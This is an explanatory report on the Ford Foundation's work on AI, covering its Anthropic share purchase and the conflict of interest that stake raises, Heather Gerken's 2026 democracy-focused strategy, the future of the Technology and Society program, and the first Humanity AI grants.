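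For Ford this was a mission investment. When the Ford Foundation set aside $1 billion for such investments, it explained that they come from the endowment and have to meet ordinary standards of risk and return. Ford usually invests through funds instead of picking companies itself. Roy Swan, who ran its mission investments, said he was "delighted" that Anthropic was interested in investors like Ford, according to ImpactAlpha's *The Brief*.

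Ford and Omidyar Network gave their reasons in an op-ed in the Observer in May 2024. They pointed out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public purpose. They also praised it for training its chatbot, Claude, on written principles, some taken from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model critiques and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then is trained on the improved versions. They urged other investors to enter the field early and put the public interest first.

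These are reasons to prefer Anthropic to a company with no such commitments. They don't show how Anthropic will behave when its purpose conflicts with its profits, because a duty to balance the two doesn't specify how much profit to give up. *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, a guest post in ImpactAlpha the same month, asked whom an AI company has an incentive to create value for and who will govern it.

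The purchase also fell short of what Walker and Taneja had asked of investors. The foundations bought existing shares from the FTX estate, so Anthropic received none of their money and did not have to accept any limits in return. The investors hoped "to be in conversation with Anthropic" about its commitments, but they have little power beyond that. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's public offering gave Amodei and six other people 50.1 percent of the votes.

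Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network defended the investment in a 2026 edition of ImpactAlpha's *The Brief*, saying that Anthropic had refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance despite "enormous government pressure". He called this "our investment thesis in action". The refusal is evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for its principles, though Kubzansky didn't claim that the foundations' shares had influenced it. Shareholders may now put pressure on Anthropic too. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company would probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it lost billions.

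The three foundations' stake in Anthropic had grown more than 30-fold by June 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*. At that rate, Ford's $5 million would have been worth more than $150 million, over ten times the 2021 annual budget of its Technology and Society program. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Ford does not appear to have said whether it still holds its Anthropic shares. The Ford Foundation's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* lists $478.8 million in mission investments at the end of 2025.

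A gain of that size creates a conflict of interest. Ford funds critics of AI companies, and as a shareholder it profits when one of those companies does well. Stricter rules could reduce the value of its shares. A group that depends on Ford's grants might also hesitate to criticize Anthropic, even if nobody at Ford asked it to. According to the financial statements, the department in charge of mission investments also makes grants, but it is unclear from the statements whether any of those grants concern AI.

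Ford does not seem to have answered this objection in public. It could reasonably say that it announced the purchase, that $5 million was a tiny part of a $16 billion endowment, and that profits from Anthropic can pay for grants to the industry's critics. But Walker and Taneja had warned business leaders not to "reap the profits of disruption and then repent through philanthropy". To avoid the same criticism, Ford would need to show that it had used its stake to change something Anthropic did.

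## What has Heather Gerken said about AI?

Heather Gerken does not appear to have made AI the subject of any major public statement since she became president. The Ford Foundation's page about her links to more than a dozen essays, conversations and travel reports, and none of the titles or summaries mentions AI. She may still have discussed it in them, but the page lists nothing like Walker's Washington Post op-ed or his Daedalus essay.

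This doesn't show that she thinks AI is unimportant. She took office a year before the midterm elections, and elections are her field.

### What she has talked about

Gerken's main subject has been democracy. In *The Urgent Work of Our Moment*, her essay on taking office, she called equality the touchstone of both Ford and democracy. In December 2025 she joined a forum on political violence at Washington National Cathedral. At the 2026 Aspen Ideas Festival she spoke on panels about bringing opponents together and moderated a discussion of voting rights.

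AI was one of the themes of the 2026 Knight Media Forum, a conference in Miami for journalists and the foundations that fund them. The Ford Foundation's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release about Gerken's conversation there, quotes her twice, but neither quotation mentions AI. In one she wanted a democracy that could "withstand the pressures it's facing right now", and in the other she said that she was optimistic but that it would take work. Her host, Maribel Pérez Wadsworth of the Knight Foundation, said that reliable information should be as standard as clean water.

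Gerken came closer to the subject of false information in *The Stakes of America's 2026 Midterm Elections*, a Time op-ed she wrote with Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary. The op-ed begins with the institutions that promised to defend elections after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, many of which have since retreated. Ford's summary describes the threats, in the foundation's own words, as "government overreach and disinformation". Disinformation here means false claims about elections, whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

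### The strategy of October 2026

On October 22, 2026, Gerken published a report to Ford's trustees, "How We Meet This Moment", which set out a new strategy for the whole foundation. The strategy is Ford's largest change of direction since Walker organized its work around inequality in 2015. According to Pollard, the new leadership sees rising autocracy and inequality as "mutually reinforcing".

Suppose a few companies become rich enough to pay for a governing party's campaigns. The party repays them with contracts and lax enforcement, which make them richer, and uses their money to stay in power long enough to rewrite the election rules. A foundation that paid only for job training would be working against a government that kept making inequality worse.

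Gerken also argues that Ford's other aims depend on democracy. She told Pollard that these aims, including equality, protection for marginalized communities and the climate, would "fall apart" without the rule of law and a working election system. For example, a lawsuit against a polluter achieves little if the government can ignore the ruling. *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation*, a podcast host's account of a conversation with her, describes her approach as a return to first principles and mentions that she has invoked a trustees' report from 1950. She called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution", according to *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026).

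She is right that most of Ford's causes need courts and elections, but that doesn't settle how much Ford should spend on them. A hospital needs electricity, but its managers still have to decide whether to spend the next dollar on a generator or a nurse.

Ford will now make grants in seven areas, none of them named for technology. It will publish a strategy for each area in stages during 2027. Until the strategies come out, the right-hand column below is only a guess at where AI could fit.

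| Funding area | AI questions that could belong there |
|---|---|
| Democratic governance and the rule of law | Government surveillance, automated decisions about benefits |
| Inclusive economies | Automation, retraining, who gains from higher productivity |
| Information as a public good | Fake videos, chatbots as a source of news, platforms' rules |
| Safety and justice | Face recognition, risk scores in court |
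| Gender equality | Fake sexual images |
| Global cooperation | International rules for AI |
| Racial justice | Bias in tenant screening, hiring and hospital software |

The most obvious place is information as a public good, which economists define as something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who don't pay. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt sheriff helps everyone in the county, including people who never subscribe, so subscriptions bring in less than the reporting is worth. AI can make this worse if a chatbot summarizes the story for readers who would otherwise have visited the newspaper's website. *Civic Information Architecture* (2026), an essay in Daedalus, says the shift from search to AI has worsened journalism's financial problems and notes that large platforms have retreated from fact-checking.

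Ford's plans for this area are still vague. In *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call*, Luttig (2026) described the aim as an information and media environment that will "strengthen rather than undermine democracy". J. Michael Luttig is a former federal judge who admires Gerken and has appeared on stage with her. His description would fit a program entirely about local newspapers or one largely about AI.

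### The future of the Technology and Society program

In September 2026, the website menu on the Ford Foundation's *Deep South Today* (2026), a profile of a news organization, still listed Technology and Society as one of nine lines of work. Another was Future of Work(ers), whose name is similar to that of Walker's essay on automation. It is unclear what will happen to either.

Ford officials have said some programs will end. They declined to tell Pollard which grantees will lose funding, and Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programs, said it was "too early to say". He promised that Ford would leave fields responsibly. In January 2027 the staff will move into three temporary units, which will manage existing grants during the transition to the new areas. The Technology and Society program will therefore probably not continue in its present form, but its staff and grantees could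 fit into several of the new areas.

Ford has a recent precedent for ending a program but continuing its work. It ended a separate program called BUILD, which gave nonprofits flexible money for their general operations, and Turner said it would become part of "the DNA of all of our grantmaking". The foundation set out the details in November. At least half of its annual program budget will go to general support lasting three to five years. From 2028, another 5 percent will pay for strengthening organizations, including their digital security. Ford also named a director to oversee the change.

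If Ford spreads its technology work across the seven areas, it could make a similar commitment, such as a minimum budget for technical expertise and a person responsible for it. Without such a commitment, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the work had spread or disappeared.

The new rules on flexible money could help technology groups in any case. A tenants' organization with a grant restricted to eviction cases can't easily hire someone to study the software that rejects applicants. With general support, it could hire that person without asking Ford first.

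### What Ford has said through Humanity AI

Ford's clearest recent statement on AI came from Lori McGlinchey, who directs its Technology and Society program. She spoke for Ford when Humanity AI announced its first grants in 2026. Ford and nine other philanthropies, including the MacArthur and Mellon foundations and Omidyar Network, founded Humanity AI as a $500 million, five-year program to make AI serve the public.

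In the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants to Shape*, McGlinchey wanted to "embed fundamental rights into the design, deployment, and governance of technology". She didn't say which rights she had in mind or give an example, but tenant screening can show what each stage might involve. A developer could design the screening program to leave out criminal charges that prosecutors dropped. A landlord who deploys it could tell rejected applicants that a program had scored them and let them correct mistakes. For governance, a regulator could have the power to inspect the program.

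She believed that people's tolerance for "unchecked technologies" was giving way to a demand for more say. The foundations cited a June 2025 Pew Research survey in which half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew also found that 55 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These figures show that concern is widespread, but an earlier survey would be needed to support the foundations' claim that it is also growing.

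The headline figure of $18 million includes $10 million that the foundations set aside for a later open call. They awarded the other $8 million right away. Ten organizations got $500,000 each, among them:

- the AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government
- the Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights and civil liberties
- the Pulitzer Center, to prepare journalists around the world to report on AI
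- Student Defense, for practical guidance to colleges adopting AI, especially poorer ones
- the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics, journalists and nonprofits

The remaining $3 million, more than a third of the money awarded, went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. It will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities can have a voice in the way AI is built and used. This is the grant closest to Gerken's interest in democratic participation. But these meetings can't make companies change their software, so the project's influence will depend largely on whether anyone with power over AI has to respond to what people say there.

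The foundations expect the grants to reinforce each other, with research supporting accountability and journalists investigating powerful companies. This is plausible because a reporter investigating hiring software needs a researcher who can test it. The foundations also want an AI industry that works for people and "not just profit", although two of them, Ford and Omidyar Network, had bought shares in Anthropic.

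### Walker and Gerken on false information

When Gerken has touched on false information, she has started with elections and the institutions that have to survive attacks on them, whereas Walker and Taneja started with the technology and asked developers for models that detect fake news. She has pointed to $80 million that Ford gave in 2026 to nonprofits working to safeguard election results. One of them, Pillars of the Community, has leaders from both parties and tries to build public confidence in voting systems.

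If a fake video appeared to show county officials destroying ballots, Walker's approach would be to catch it before it spread. If detection failed, a group like Pillars of the Community could ask respected Republicans and Democrats to explain how the county had counted its votes. The same response would work against a rumor that involved no AI. In either case, voters would have to trust the other party's representative, or at least their own. Gerken seems aware of this difficulty. She told Pollard that her team was "thinking hard" about how to strengthen institutions if the country stays completely polarized, though she gave no details.

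Gerken did not present the election grants as an answer to AI. The grants would not help a private person whose face appears in a fake video, but detection might. A foundation of Ford's size could pay for both the grants and detection.

### Does a focus on democracy cover AI's harms?

The best reason to think so is that most remedies for biased AI depend on institutions that Gerken wants to protect. Robert Williams' settlement with Detroit matters because a federal court can enforce it. Regulators, whom Walker counted among his "referees", need a government that lets them work. If courts lost their independence, another study of biased software might not change anything. Several of the seven areas also overlap with Walker's concerns, especially those on racial justice and on safety and justice.

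But democracies with working courts have produced many biased systems. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was in use across the United States before outsiders measured its bias. Patients couldn't sue over an error they didn't know about, and voters couldn't demand that anyone fix it. Free elections can even make things worse for a minority if most voters like a policing tool whose mistakes mainly affect other people.

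Finding such errors takes people who can get the data and analyze it, and the Technology and Society program was set up to support them. In the Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy*, the program argued that investing in public interest technology helps civil society understand new technologies and "anticipate and thwart potential harms". A program on policing might hire people with these skills, but it might also spend its whole budget on lawyers and organizers. Health care is at greater risk of being overlooked because none of the seven areas is named for it. None of the first Humanity AI grants mentioned health care, housing or policing in its stated purpose, though the civil rights grant could cover all three.

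Foundation funding for democracy roughly tripled between 2016 and 2020, according to figures Pollard cited from the research service Candid, and the Open Society Foundations pledged another $300 million in May 2026. But Ford described itself as one of the few private foundations to focus on technology and society. Humanity AI has brought in more money since then, but a technology group that lost its Ford grant would probably still have fewer other funders to approach than a voting rights group would.

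Gerken's strategy could therefore protect the courts and regulators that deal with biased AI while leaving them with fewer cases to act on. Ford could avoid that by funding technical investigators within the new areas. The strategies due in 2027 should show whether it will.
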